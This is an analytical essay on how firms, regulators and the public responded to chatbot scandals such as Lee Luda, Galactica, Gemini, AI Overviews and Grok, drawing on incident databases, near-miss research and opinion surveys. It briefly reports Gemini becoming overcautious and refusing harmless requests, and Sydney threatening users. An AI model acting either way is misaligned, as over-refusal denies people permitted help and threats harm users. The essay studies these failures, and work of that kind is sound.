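*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) compared the remedies that experts recommend with those that companies and governments use. It started from a list by MIT researchers, who had collected 831 recommended safeguards from 13 published frameworks and sorted them into 23 types. Testing and auditing came up most often (127 times), followed by risk management (125).

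Popchanovska and colleagues then pooled 9,705 news articles from three incident collections. They had a language model extract every measure that an article explicitly mentioned, and it found at least one in 6,893 articles. Many of the measures did not fit the 23 recommended types, so the researchers added nine, including switching off a feature, restricting who may use a system, investigating the incident, lawsuits, regulators' orders, compensation, and denial. The model assigned 23,994 labels, of which 9,629 (40%) went to the new types. The paper reports this as a 67% expansion because it divides the labels for the new types by those for the old ones.

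The list of recommended safeguards thus left out two-fifths of what happens after a real failure. Most of the frameworks describe how to prevent a failure, so this isn't quite a fault in them. Still, much of what the new types describe is either pressure from courts and regulators or what this history has called a patch.

The figures are a poor guide to how often companies fix anything. They count denial as a mitigation, even when a company refuses to admit a problem. They also count articles, so a scandal with a hundred articles counts a hundred times as much as a scandal with one. Most importantly, journalists write most of their articles in the first days after a failure, when a company has had time only for a patch. If a company rebuilt its testing a year later, probably no article would report it.

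Counts like these need to be read alongside episodes that have been followed for longer. Besides Microsoft's and xAI's, four chatbot scandals have gone on long enough to show what happened after the patch.

### Lee Luda and Galactica

The South Korean company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, in December 2020. Around 750,000 people talked to it within three weeks. It made hateful remarks about lesbians, disabled people and Black people, and users noticed that it sometimes produced what looked like real names and addresses. Scatter Lab had built the bot from private KakaoTalk messages that people had uploaded to another of its apps, which analyzed their relationships. Luda selected its replies from sentences that young women had written. The company suspended it in January 2021.

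In April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000, for using people's messages without proper consent. Its chatbot Luda stayed offline until October 2022. According to the company, the new version wrote its own sentences instead of reusing people's messages, was trained on data stripped of personal details, and had a system for detecting abusive conversation. Scatter Lab also ran limited trials for months before the relaunch, which caused no scandal as large as the first. This was the most thorough correction in the group, even though the fine was small.

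Meta's Galactica was a language model for scientists, trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and other texts. Meta released a public demo on November 15, 2022. Users soon got it to write fluent nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space and false papers credited to real researchers. Meta took the demo down after three days. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, complained that critics had spoiled the fun by casually misusing it.

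Meta lost almost nothing by withdrawing Galactica because nobody depended on the demonstration. It isn't clear that the company learned much about false information, since Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to offer false medical information. Meta's rivals may have learned the clearest lesson. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released thirteen days after Galactica came down, also invented facts and references, but it became one of the fastest-growing products in history. A company comparing the two could reasonably conclude that a polite manner matters more than accuracy.

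### Google's two failures of 2024

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew Nazi-era German soldiers, American founding fathers and popes as people of various races. Google stopped it from making pictures of people on February 22. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to exclude cases where that made no sense. He said the model had also become too cautious over time and refused some harmless requests.

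Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees the results were unacceptable and promised structural changes, better launch processes, and more thorough evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). Cofounder Sergey Brin blamed insufficient testing. Demis Hassabis had expected the feature back within weeks, but Google began restoring it only at the end of August, with a new image model. As stated, this response fits what Argyris called double-loop learning, because management questioned how it decided to launch.

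On May 14, less than three months after Pichai's promise, Google began placing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above the search results of everyone in the United States. Within days, the summaries included advice to mix glue into pizza sauce, apparently taken from an old joke on Reddit, and to eat a small rock every day, which came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Liz Reid, the head of search, said on May 30 that Google had tested the feature extensively, but that nothing was quite like having millions of people use it. Kevin Scott and Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft had said much the same after Sydney.

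Google made more than a dozen technical changes, according to Reid. It relied less on posts by ordinary users, filtered out satire, and tried to detect nonsensical questions. It kept AI Overviews and by October had extended the feature to more than 100 countries. In April 2025 people found that AI Overviews would confidently explain idioms they had made up, such as "you can't lick a badger twice". In January 2026 The Guardian reported that AI Overviews had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food, which specialists considered the opposite of good advice.

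Google's faults in image generation and search were different problems, and different teams worked on them. But Pichai had promised to change how Google launches AI products, and AI Overviews was its next big launch. Either the changes had not reached search by May or they were not enough.

| Episode | Depth of fix | Recurrence | Cost to the company | Law used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Luda, 2021 | Offline 21 months, then new model, new data and long trials | None of similar scale | Small fine, lost service, lawsuits | Privacy law |
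| Galactica, 2022 | Demonstration withdrawn | False information still a problem in later Meta chatbots | Embarrassment | None |
| Sydney, 2023 | Conversation limits, then changes to the model | Rarer, but scattered cases in 2024 | Little | None |
| Gemini images, 2024 | Feature off for six months, new model, promised launch reforms | Different failure in search within three months | Sharp one-day fall in share price | None |
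| AI Overviews, 2024 | A dozen or more technical changes | Nonsense in 2025, wrong medical advice in 2026 | Ridicule | None |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | New prompt, rebuilt code, overdue safety documents | Holocaust denial in November 2025 | Small and partly reversed | Local speech laws, such as Turkey's |
| Grok's images, 2025–26 | Filters, some only in Britain | Still possible after the first repair | Temporary blocks, investigations, lawsuits | Laws on intimate images, child abuse material, data and platforms |

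### Whether victims and laws make a difference

Knowing who is responsible for an AI system does little by itself to prompt a response. Richards and colleagues found that the same organization had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Cases where nobody knew who had built or used the system made up 9% of all incidents but 29% of those with responses. About 80% of these cases involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people, and the responses came from society at large.

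Their fullest example comes from a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where students passed around fake nude pictures of classmates in 2023. Parents organized, the police investigated, a 14-year-old victim lobbied in Washington, and state lawmakers promised a new criminal law. Grok's image scandal also had identifiable victims. It followed the same course on a larger scale and ended in the European ban.

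A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft answered Tay's abuse of ordinary users with a blog post, but when one of its systems harmed an organization, it opened an official investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues suggest that organizations have more power than individual users to demand a response. They call the evidence tentative, and the comparison rests on very few cases.

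Existing law is a better predictor. Among the incidents that drew a response, Richards and colleagues looked at the seven in which a company's own system had harmed its users. In three, public authorities held the company to account under laws including those on trade and personal data. In the other four, the responses were mostly slight, ranging from a statement to the temporary removal of a feature. The pattern is similar outside the technology industry. Detroit's police tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, the only response Richards and colleagues found among the government uses of AI they studied.

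The Lee Luda case suggests why the law has this effect. The regulator punished Scatter Lab for the messages it had used to build the bot, not for the slurs that most news reports covered. A filter on the bot's output could not make the collection of those messages lawful, so the company had to change its training data. If South Korea's law had dealt only with offensive speech, a filter would have been the cheapest way to comply.

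This fits the Grok posts too, since the speech laws they broke applied to particular posts, which xAI could simply delete.

The size of the penalty seems to matter less. Popchanovska and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer about $482 because its website's chatbot had invented a refund policy, and they say the airline then suspended the chatbot. The sum was trivial, but the ruling made the airline answerable for whatever the chatbot told customers. However, an airline can easily do without a chatbot, whereas Google's management sees AI summaries as the future of its main business. That probably explains more about Google's rapid return to expanding them in 2024 than the absence of a law does.

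### What the stock market punished

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is the best test of whether investors can force a correction. In February 2023, Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a sample answer claiming that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. An observatory in Chile had done so in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on February 8, and Alphabet's market value fell by more than $100 billion that day. A year later, in the first days after the Gemini images, its shares fell about 4% in one day, a loss of roughly $90 billion.

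These are by far the largest sums in this history, and Google responded differently to each. After Gemini, it kept a feature switched off for six months. After Bard, it said the error showed the need for rigorous testing and gave the chatbot to outside testers, but it opened Bard to the public on March 21, six weeks later. That April, Bloomberg reported that some employees who had tried Bard before its launch had called it a pathological liar and asked the company not to release it.

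Google's $100 billion loss in market value in 2023 gave it a reason to move faster rather than more cautiously, even if a factual error set off the loss. Microsoft had presented the new Bing the day before, and Google's own event in Paris on the day of the fall had disappointed investors. Popchanovska and colleagues link the drop to doubts about whether Google was technically ready to compete in AI. In 2024 the complaint was that Google had released something foolish and politically slanted, which gave it a reason to stop. The shares had fallen further in 2023, by nearly 8%, so the size of the fall cannot explain why Google was more cautious in 2024.

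Changes in share price are also hard to attribute to a single incident, because prices respond to everything investors learn that day and the lost value can return within weeks. During the Gemini episode, Google also faced furious criticism from American conservatives, among other pressures, and could easily switch off the feature without damaging search. No one can tell from this case alone which of these factors drove Google's response. Seven episodes chosen because they became famous can suggest that a law matters more than a market loss, but they can't establish it.

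### What the records leave out

The collections depend on journalists, who prefer surprising stories. Richards and colleagues warn that the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English-language reports and that a handful of people have submitted hundreds of them. One prolific contributor told them that they stop looking for articles about an incident when new ones add nothing or when they run out of time. The number of articles on file therefore doesn't measure how much attention an incident received, and an incident may have had later consequences that nobody recorded.

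Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, add that the collections define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, while the monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses a definition centered on actual harm. Nobody has settled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, which makes recurrence difficult to measure from these records.

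The larger gap is in failures that nobody reports. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model review 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from between April 2023 and May 2024. The model judged that something had gone wrong in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those cases the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was openly visible, and the rest were mixed. The openly visible failures alone came to 7,632 conversations, about eight times the total number of incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025.

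Those figures overstate how many failures would interest a newspaper. "Failure" here includes an answer that misses what the user wanted, and most of the conversations were a single question, so a disappointed user may simply have left. When Potts and Sudhof counted only longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. They also gave 2,000 of the old single questions to four newer models. The failure rate dropped from about 42% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. No real users reacted to the new answers, so this test mainly shows that newer models make fewer mistakes.

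One common type of invisible failure is a wrong answer that the chatbot gives with complete confidence and the user accepts. The medical advice in AI Overviews fits this description better than the suggestion to put glue on pizza. The glue suggestion was obviously absurd, so it became a joke within days and Google fixed it within two weeks. The advice on pancreatic cancer sounded sensible, and reporters had to consult specialists to find the error. Public ridicule seems to make companies focus their repairs on the failures that users are least likely to believe.

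The records are just as incomplete about what happens inside companies. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an organization may change its practices without disclosing it, so their figures probably understate reform. Studies can also overstate reform, since most of them would count Pichai's promise of better launch processes, though nobody outside Google can check how much changed. In a blog post about its first eight years, the AI Incident Database warned that the effort to collect safety data was probably at an impasse. As a solution, it proposed that companies better integrate their legal and engineering departments.

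## Near misses in experiments and in industrial safety records

News reports cannot show how people would have behaved without the earlier scandals, but an experiment can test this on a small scale. Researchers describe the same danger to two groups, tell only one group that others took the risk and escaped harm only by luck, and compare their choices. If harmless episodes accustom people to danger, those who heard about the lucky escapes should be less careful.

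### Felt risk and calculated risk

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. The lucky manager was rated about the same as the successful one, and the manager whose mission failed was rated lower. Even the NASA employees and contractors treated a near miss as a success. An organization that judges managers this way has little reason to examine what almost went wrong.

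In the next set of studies, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and could risk damaging its wheels. Some were students playing for payoffs, who entered the rover's operations day by day and could look up estimates of wheel damage. Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement describes how one experiment isolated the effect of near-miss information. Both groups saw the same data on past failures, but only one read a final paragraph about near misses. People with the near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

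The participants might simply have learned something, since a risk that others have survived may be smaller than it looks. Dillon and Tinsley examined this explanation among others, but their analysis favored a different one. Near-miss information made the choice feel less dangerous without necessarily lowering participants' estimates of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people estimate probability by following rules, whereas a feeling of danger comes from associations, and a lucky escape associates the hazard with a good outcome. If that is right, a survey that asks people for the odds of an AI disaster could miss the effect, because their answers would stay the same while their behavior changed.

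How much a near miss should reassure someone depends on what they already know. In *What Kind of Near-miss Was Ebola?* (2014), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman gives the example of a tank that might explode. A safety professional knows roughly how many near misses occur for every explosion. If the ratio is 50 to 1, there is an 18% chance of at least one explosion in ten more near misses, so each one is a warning. Most employees don't have such a ratio in mind, so they take hundreds of near misses without an explosion as evidence that the tank is safe, which Sandman calls natural and rational. A safety officer who reports a near miss to alarm the staff may therefore reassure them.

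### Disasters avoided and disasters that almost happened

Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found the same pattern with hurricanes, in research described in ASIS International's *Prior near misses make people overconfident in emergency situations* (2011). People who knew that earlier storms had spared them by chance treated the next storm as less dangerous. They were less likely to buy flood insurance, and less likely to evacuate even when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

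*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined how people interpret near misses in three settings: a household deciding whether to evacuate, a Caribbean cruise during hurricane season, and deepwater oil drilling. The participants ranged from laypeople to those with experience of the hazards. Those who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took greater risks. The effect weakened or disappeared when participants saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

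The researchers call the first reading a *resilient* near miss and the second a *vulnerable* one. The same event can support both readings. In Dillon's *Close encounters*, an account of this work for disaster planners, a chance arrangement of trees saves a house from a mudslide. The owner could conclude that the house is in a safe spot, or that only a few trees protected the family. Dillon thinks a near miss changes how bad people expect the event to be, but mostly not how likely they think it is. She therefore doubts that facts about cost and probability are enough to make people prepare.

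According to Sandman's summary of the research, people who heard about a resilient near miss took substantially fewer precautions than people who had heard of no near miss. People who heard about a vulnerable one took about as many, so stressing the danger only canceled the reassurance. Dillon describes vulnerable near misses more favorably, but she compares people who read about them with people who read the resilient version. The correction hypothesis requires that people who know about a harmless failure become more careful than they would have been if it had never happened, and these experiments give that little support.

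Some people tend to see near misses as signs of vulnerability, and others as signs of resilience, before they hear any details. For *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, researchers recruited 298 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and narrowed 21 questionnaire items to the ten that best measured this tendency. The resulting score predicted how respondents reacted to a description of a disaster that nearly happened. One online sample and an imagined event are thin evidence for a stable trait, but the result may help explain why people who read the same Sydney transcripts disagreed so strongly.

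Near misses with real hurricanes have not always made people complacent. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two storms in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran threatened later that year, the wasted trip played only a minor role in their decisions. But these people had obeyed the first warning, so Bertha's change of course did not reward them for taking a risk, whereas the participants in the experiments learned about risks that had turned out well.

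### Rockets and railroads

Organizations have more time to think than participants in an experiment, and some industries have kept records of their failures for decades. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, used worldwide data on orbital launches from 1957 to 2004 to predict whether a launch would fail based on how many earlier successes and failures the organization had. They found that organizations learned more from failures than from successes, that what they learned from failures faded more slowly, and that the size of a failure affected how much they learned.

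The model sorts launches into failures and successes, so a rocket that reached orbit by luck counts as a success, which can conceal a serious fault. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis and hit one of its boosters. Atlantis came home safely, and NASA did not classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, its formal label for such problems. Three months later, foam from the same part of the tank broke open Columbia's wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return. Within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, investigators had reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews. NASA grounded its fleet only after the second strike, although the fault was nearly the same both times.

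In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Dahlin and Baum (2007) analyzed the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They modeled how each railroad's accident cost per mile related to the operating and accident experience of that railroad and of others, taking into account its aspiration level, the accident rate it could expect to achieve. When a railroad's accident rate was close to that level, it learned mainly from its own experience. When the rate was well above or below, it learned less from its own experience and more from other railroads.

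This suggests that a bad failure leads a company to look for ideas elsewhere, while an ordinary one leads it to adjust what it already does. The data are weaker evidence for the present question because they cover only accidents that cost money, and because mergers reduced dozens of large railroads to fewer than ten over the period, making it hard to separate one company's experience from another's.

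In a later chapter, *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum distinguish four ways in which a railroad can learn from accidents. It can analyze its own accidents, copy what another company did after one, adopt the recommendations of an outside agency that investigated a particular accident, or comply with rules that regulators wrote after studying accidents across the industry. Their subtitle stresses the importance of third parties. Chatbot developers have mostly had the first two ways of learning, although the European ban that followed Grok's images is an example of the fourth.

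### Airlines and the variety of causes

The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board records both accidents, which involve death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and incidents, which are less serious but affect or could affect safety. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) analyzed 1,346 of these events at 310 airlines between 1983 and 1997 and sorted their causes into 23 categories. Its model predicted each airline's rate of accidents and incidents from its events in the previous three years, giving recent ones more weight. The controls included the airline's size, age and profits and the experience of the industry as a whole.

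The average rate was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures. The table shows how much that rate changed when a feature of an airline's recent record rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely airlines differed.

| Feature of the previous three years | Change in events per 100,000 departures |
|---|---|
| More accidents and incidents | −0.20 |
| More varied causes within each event | −0.88 |
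| More varied causes across all events | −1.66 |
| More severe events | +1.46 |

The variety of past failures made a large difference, while their number made little. An airline executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about two accidents the airline had within a year, one after a pilot took off without de-icing and the other after mechanics forgot to put back the covers on an engine part. Because the accidents seemed unrelated, the airline looked deeper and found a culture that put on-time departures first. If both had involved ice, it could have blamed the pilots. Airlines with a more varied record also went on to have fewer pilot errors, which fits this explanation, although the pilots themselves might have learned more from varied events.

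Airlines that had more errors of one type did not have fewer errors of that type later, except in accidents with a single cause. This result casts some doubt on the idea that a developer will eventually fix a problem because the same scandal keeps happening.

The findings have limits. Variety did not help the dozen largest carriers, which improved along with the industry. Airlines with nearly uniform fleets had fewer events after severe ones, the opposite of the overall pattern, so the last row of the table may reflect troubled airlines more than an inability to learn. Airlines with more events also tend to have more varied ones, so the two effects are hard to separate. Airlines also reported incidents less consistently than accidents, which are hard to hide. However, the Federal Aviation Administration introduced a computerized surveillance system in 1984 that greatly increased the number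 of incidents on record.

### Learning that appears in random numbers

All three of these studies face a statistical objection. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, noticed that interviews and observation suggest organizations rarely learn from failure, while statistical studies keep finding that they do. They tested the usual statistical method on a simulated organization that could not learn, because each of its 1,000 attempts had the same 1% chance of failing regardless of earlier results. In their main example, the method still indicated that each past failure cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, three times the actual risk.

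The error comes from how the method counts past successes and failures. Between one failure and the next, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises, and each such stretch ends in a failure by definition. Within every complete stretch, failure therefore seems to become more likely as successes accumulate. The overall risk is not rising, so the calculation offsets this false trend by treating past failures as protective. A second problem is that running totals only ever grow, which distorts the standard test of whether a result could be due to chance. In the simulations, the test gave a false alarm about half the time instead of the intended 5%.

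Bennett and Snyder then applied a more reliable method to real liver transplants, testing whether one operation's outcome affected the next few. They found little evidence that surgeons learned from failure, and by some measures a failure made another one more likely.

Bennett and Snyder name all three studies as examples of the approach but did not rerun any of them. Madsen and Desai's model is the most open to their criticism because it uses the two running totals in exactly the form they tested. Haunschild and Sullivan's study is probably less vulnerable, since its counts cover only three years and its main finding concerns the variety of failures rather than their number. Liver surgery may also be a field in which a single death teaches a surgeon little. Still, the evidence that organizations learn from failure is weaker than the number of published studies suggests.

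### Which airline near misses taught anything

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) combines the two lines of research and is the study closest to the question of harmless scandals. It uses American data from 1990 to 2007 and a model for counts of rare events that compares each airline with its own record at other times. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but improved after near misses only if the event carried obvious signs of major risk.

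Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines pay attention to a fire on board or ice on the wings, because these have caused accidents before. They look less closely at a plane that rolls on the runway when it should be standing still, which had not yet caused one. Madsen recommended that airlines examine events the industry once considered unacceptable but now regards as normal because it sees them so often, according to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016). This closely resembles Vaughan's account of the O-rings, even though Madsen says airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does.

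The first flaw Bennett and Snyder identified matters less for this result, because it arises when past and present failures come from the same series, and near misses and accidents are counted separately. But accidents are so rare that the figures might not show a small benefit from studying harmless-looking events. Fires and ice may also be easier to prevent than a plane rolling at the wrong moment, in which case airlines could have tried equally hard to prevent all of them and succeeded only with fires and ice.

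### Learning, then forgetting

An organization can learn from a failure and then forget what it learned. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed this idea from NASA's two shuttle disasters. A serious error pushes an organization toward safety and away from other goals, such as efficiency or new products. Over time the error's influence weakens and the organization returns to its other goals, which leads to the next error.

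Researchers tested the theory on all 146 pharmaceutical companies that introduced an approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*. After a serious error with a drug, a company ran more extensive clinical trials and published more articles about the results, but the effect then faded. Trials and articles are indirect measures of how much a company cares about safety, and a regulator's demands can influence both. Eight years is also a short time to observe a cycle.

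The researchers suggest that companies forget because journalists and the public move on, which removes outside pressure, and because early success in preventing another failure creates a false sense of security. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* adds staff turnover, reorganization and changes of leadership. A good repair can therefore lead to an accident-free period and fading attention, both of which can help to undo the repair.

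### Why the experiments and the records differ

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. A rocket explosion and a train wreck are plain failures, and Dillon and Tinsley's participants also treated failure differently from a near miss. Keith, Horvath and Klamar (2020) found in *The more severe the merrier* that individuals also learn more from an error at work when its consequences are worse. The airline records agree with the experiments on harmless events that don't look dangerous. It remains to be explained how airlines learn from some near misses when people in experiments tend to find them reassuring.

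Investigation probably explains much of the difference. Participants in an experiment read a few sentences and decide alone, while airlines employ people to investigate what went wrong. An LSE review of Carl Macrae's research on airline close calls describes the investigators' rules and habits, including ways to interpret a brief departure from normal and protections that encourage staff to report errors in an industry sensitive to misconduct. In Sandman's terms, the investigators already know the risk, so they don't take each close call as proof of safety.

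Under reporting rules, someone reviews an event even if nobody is alarmed by it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, as quoted by Georgetown University, counts any event that "could have affected" safety as an incident, even if it ended well. Hospitals lack such rules. According to *Near-misses are an opportunity to improve patient safety* (Van Spall, Kassam and Tollefson, 2015), medicine makes too little use of its near misses because staff underreport them and lack a clear definition of what to report.

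Even with investigators and reporting rules, airlines learned mainly from events already labeled dangerous, and most of those labels came from earlier crashes. So some of what looks like learning from near misses is delayed learning from disasters.

The experiments measure people's choices, while the industrial data measure accident rates, which better engines and weather forecasts can lower even if managers become complacent.

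### How much of this applies to chatbots

Most chatbot episodes are not near misses in the strict sense. Sydney could not have carried out its threats, so luck played no part in the outcome. Copilot's callous reply to a user who had mentioned post-traumatic stress disorder comes closer, because its effect depended on who read it.

Engineers can measure a physical near miss, as they did with the O-rings, though they still misjudged the danger. No one has a comparable measure of how close a conversation came to causing a death, so people can choose the resilient or the vulnerable reading, and the developer often explains first. Microsoft blamed long conversations for Sydney's behavior and xAI blamed old instructions for Grok's posts, and both explanations encourage the resilient reading. Critics such as Gwern offer the vulnerable one. Dillon says nobody yet knows which reading prevails when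 people who hold different ones decide together.

A first scandal also reveals that a hazard exists, an effect the experiments did not test. Dillon and Tinsley gave both of their groups the same failure data, so everyone knew about the hazard, and only one group learned that others had been lucky. Before February 2023, few people had imagined that a search engine might threaten them. From the reports about Sydney, they learned both that this could happen and that nobody had been hurt. The episode could therefore have raised concern overall, even if the lack of casualties limited the increase. A fifth scandal of the same kind reveals much less about the hazard and mainly adds another harmless outcome. If the experiments are a guide, inoculation should become more likely with each repetition and may not occur at all the first time.

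The experimental results probably apply best to the people at a company who approve releases, since they make repeated decisions about a risk and see how earlier ones turned out. A launch that embarrasses the company but harms nobody on record and brings in users, as the launch of the new Bing did, is easy to remember as a success. Dillon and Tinsley's NASA participants made much the same judgment. The results apply less well to newspaper readers, who usually have no decision to make.

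The industrial statistics transfer less well. Haunschild and Sullivan could compare an airline's rate with its record over three years because it flew similar aircraft throughout and its departures were counted. xAI, by contrast, released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July. If Grok had misbehaved less often that autumn, the cause could have been lessons the company learned or unrelated differences in the new model. Few companies publish how many conversations their chatbots hold, so outsiders could not calculate a rate anyway. The estimates in the table above should not be applied to chatbots.

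The airline finding about obvious danger depends less on a stable product, because it concerns what managers notice. It fits the case of AI Overviews, where Google responded faster to absurd errors than to plausible ones. The finding about variety is harder to apply. Grok's failures in 2025 had several immediate causes, and xAI publicly explained each one separately. An airline in Haunschild and Sullivan's study might have looked for a common cause, which in Grok's case could be pressure to change the chatbot's political tone quickly. No outside investigator classified the causes of Grok's failures, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board does this for airlines.

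Companies can forget past failures whatever they make, and AI companies have most of the conditions that encourage forgetting. They change staff and leaders often and release new products every few months. Even serious drug errors, which can injure patients, have effects on companies that fade, so the effect of an embarrassing chatbot conversation probably fades sooner. Companies can guard against forgetting by turning a failure into a permanent test that every later model must pass, as OpenAI says it did in 2026 with the failures of its long-running model. Such a test keeps working after the people who remember the failure have left, unless someone removes it to meet a launch date.

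## Public attention and opinion after AI scandals

A company can turn a chatbot's failure into a permanent test, but the public has no similar way to preserve the lesson. A scandal has a lasting effect on people only if they remember it, become more worried about AI, or change which products they use. People who say the public has gone numb often fail to distinguish these effects, although someone can forget the Sydney scandal within a week, worry about AI more than ever, and still use a chatbot every day.

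### How long people pay attention

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle, using the American environmental movement as his main example. At first only specialists care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which becomes eager to solve it quickly. Enthusiasm fades when people realize what a solution would cost, some grow discouraged or bored, and another problem takes over. But Downs thought that agencies and programs founded at the peak of public interest tend to outlast it, so a problem that has been through the cycle usually still gets more attention and effort than one the public never discovered.

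Chatbot scandals seem to go through a shortened version of Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which the public loses interest after learning what a solution would require. Microsoft limited Sydney's conversations the day after Kevin Roose's article, and xAI shut down Grok's account on the day of its Hitler posts. Such quick patches make the problem look solved without any sacrifice, so people may never argue about what a real solution would require. The scandal over Grok's images of real people was an exception, partly because European legislators were already considering a suitable bill when attention peaked.

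Attention to cultural products such as songs, films, patents and athletes' careers tends to fade in two phases. It drops quickly while people are still talking about them, then slowly as records keep them available. A simple model treats talk and records as two stocks. Each week, most of the talk dies out and a small part turns into records, which fade much more slowly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that talk about a chatbot scandal shrinks by 80% a week, that 5% of each week's talk becomes records, and that the attention records draw falls by 2% a week. The records might be a court ruling, a line in a regulator's checklist or an entry in an incident database. If attention starts at 100, it falls to 25 after one week and about 7 after three weeks, but it is still near 4 after six months. If twice the share of talk became records and talk still shrank by 80% a week, attention after the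 first month would nearly double, but attention in the first week would change much less. In this model, two scandals that get equal attention in their first days can get very different amounts months later.

The model's time scales are a poor guide to scandals, since the phase of talk lasts about five or six years for songs but decades for athletes. A weekly count of searches or headlines about Sydney or Grok would be a better guide, though it would measure interest rather than concern. The companies' behavior is only an indirect sign. Microsoft began to loosen its conversation limit four days after imposing it, and xAI unveiled Grok 4 the day after the Hitler posts, which suggests that neither company expected the attention to last.

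### Whether worry rises after a scandal

Few surveys have repeated the same question since before Sydney. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the most useful results. It lists every time Pew has asked Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel, though the 2021 survey used slightly different wording. The last column adds the main chatbot episodes since the previous survey.

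| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | Episodes since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | Galactica |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | Sydney |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | Gemini's images, AI Overviews |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | Grok in February and May |
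| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | Grok's Hitler posts, Grok's images |

Concern rose sharply only once, by 14 points within eight months of the December 2022 survey. That survey began less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the following months brought Sydney, many Americans' first contact with a capable chatbot, the release of GPT-4, and a public statement by leading researchers that AI might cause human extinction. Because the survey wasn't repeated in between, its results can't show how much each event contributed.

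Americans' concern about AI has stayed level since August 2023, through at least six widely reported episodes. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the difference between two surveys of that size has a margin of about 2.5 points, and none of the changes since August 2023 is larger than that. Pew Research Center's (2026) chart heading, that Americans "have grown more concerned about AI over time", is correct for the whole period, but nearly all the growth happened before August 2023.

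A yearly survey can still miss changes in opinion. Grok praised Hitler about three weeks after Pew's 2025 survey ended, and Pew did not ask again for almost a year, so its surveys would have missed a rise in concern that lasted only until Christmas. The question also doesn't measure whether people who were already more concerned than excited became more concerned.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a different trend because it measures whether people think AI does more harm than good. The share of Americans who thought so fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Timing alone is weak evidence of the scandals' effects, since it would suggest that the Gemini and AI Overviews scandals of 2024 reassured people and that Grok's later ones alarmed them.

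Concern about jobs is a more plausible explanation for the recent rise. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade rose from 73% to 79% in the same year. Among adults under 30 it rose from 62% to 75%, and this group also had the largest increase in the belief that AI does more harm than good, from 36% to 47%. The same young people may not have changed both answers, but a scandal about Grok gives no obvious reason to expect fewer jobs.

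Gallup also asks whether Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, which is closer to what a scandal is about. In 2026, 27% trusted them at least somewhat, down from 31% the year before but still above 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%. Grok may have contributed to that drop, but so may anything else young people disliked about companies' use of AI that year.

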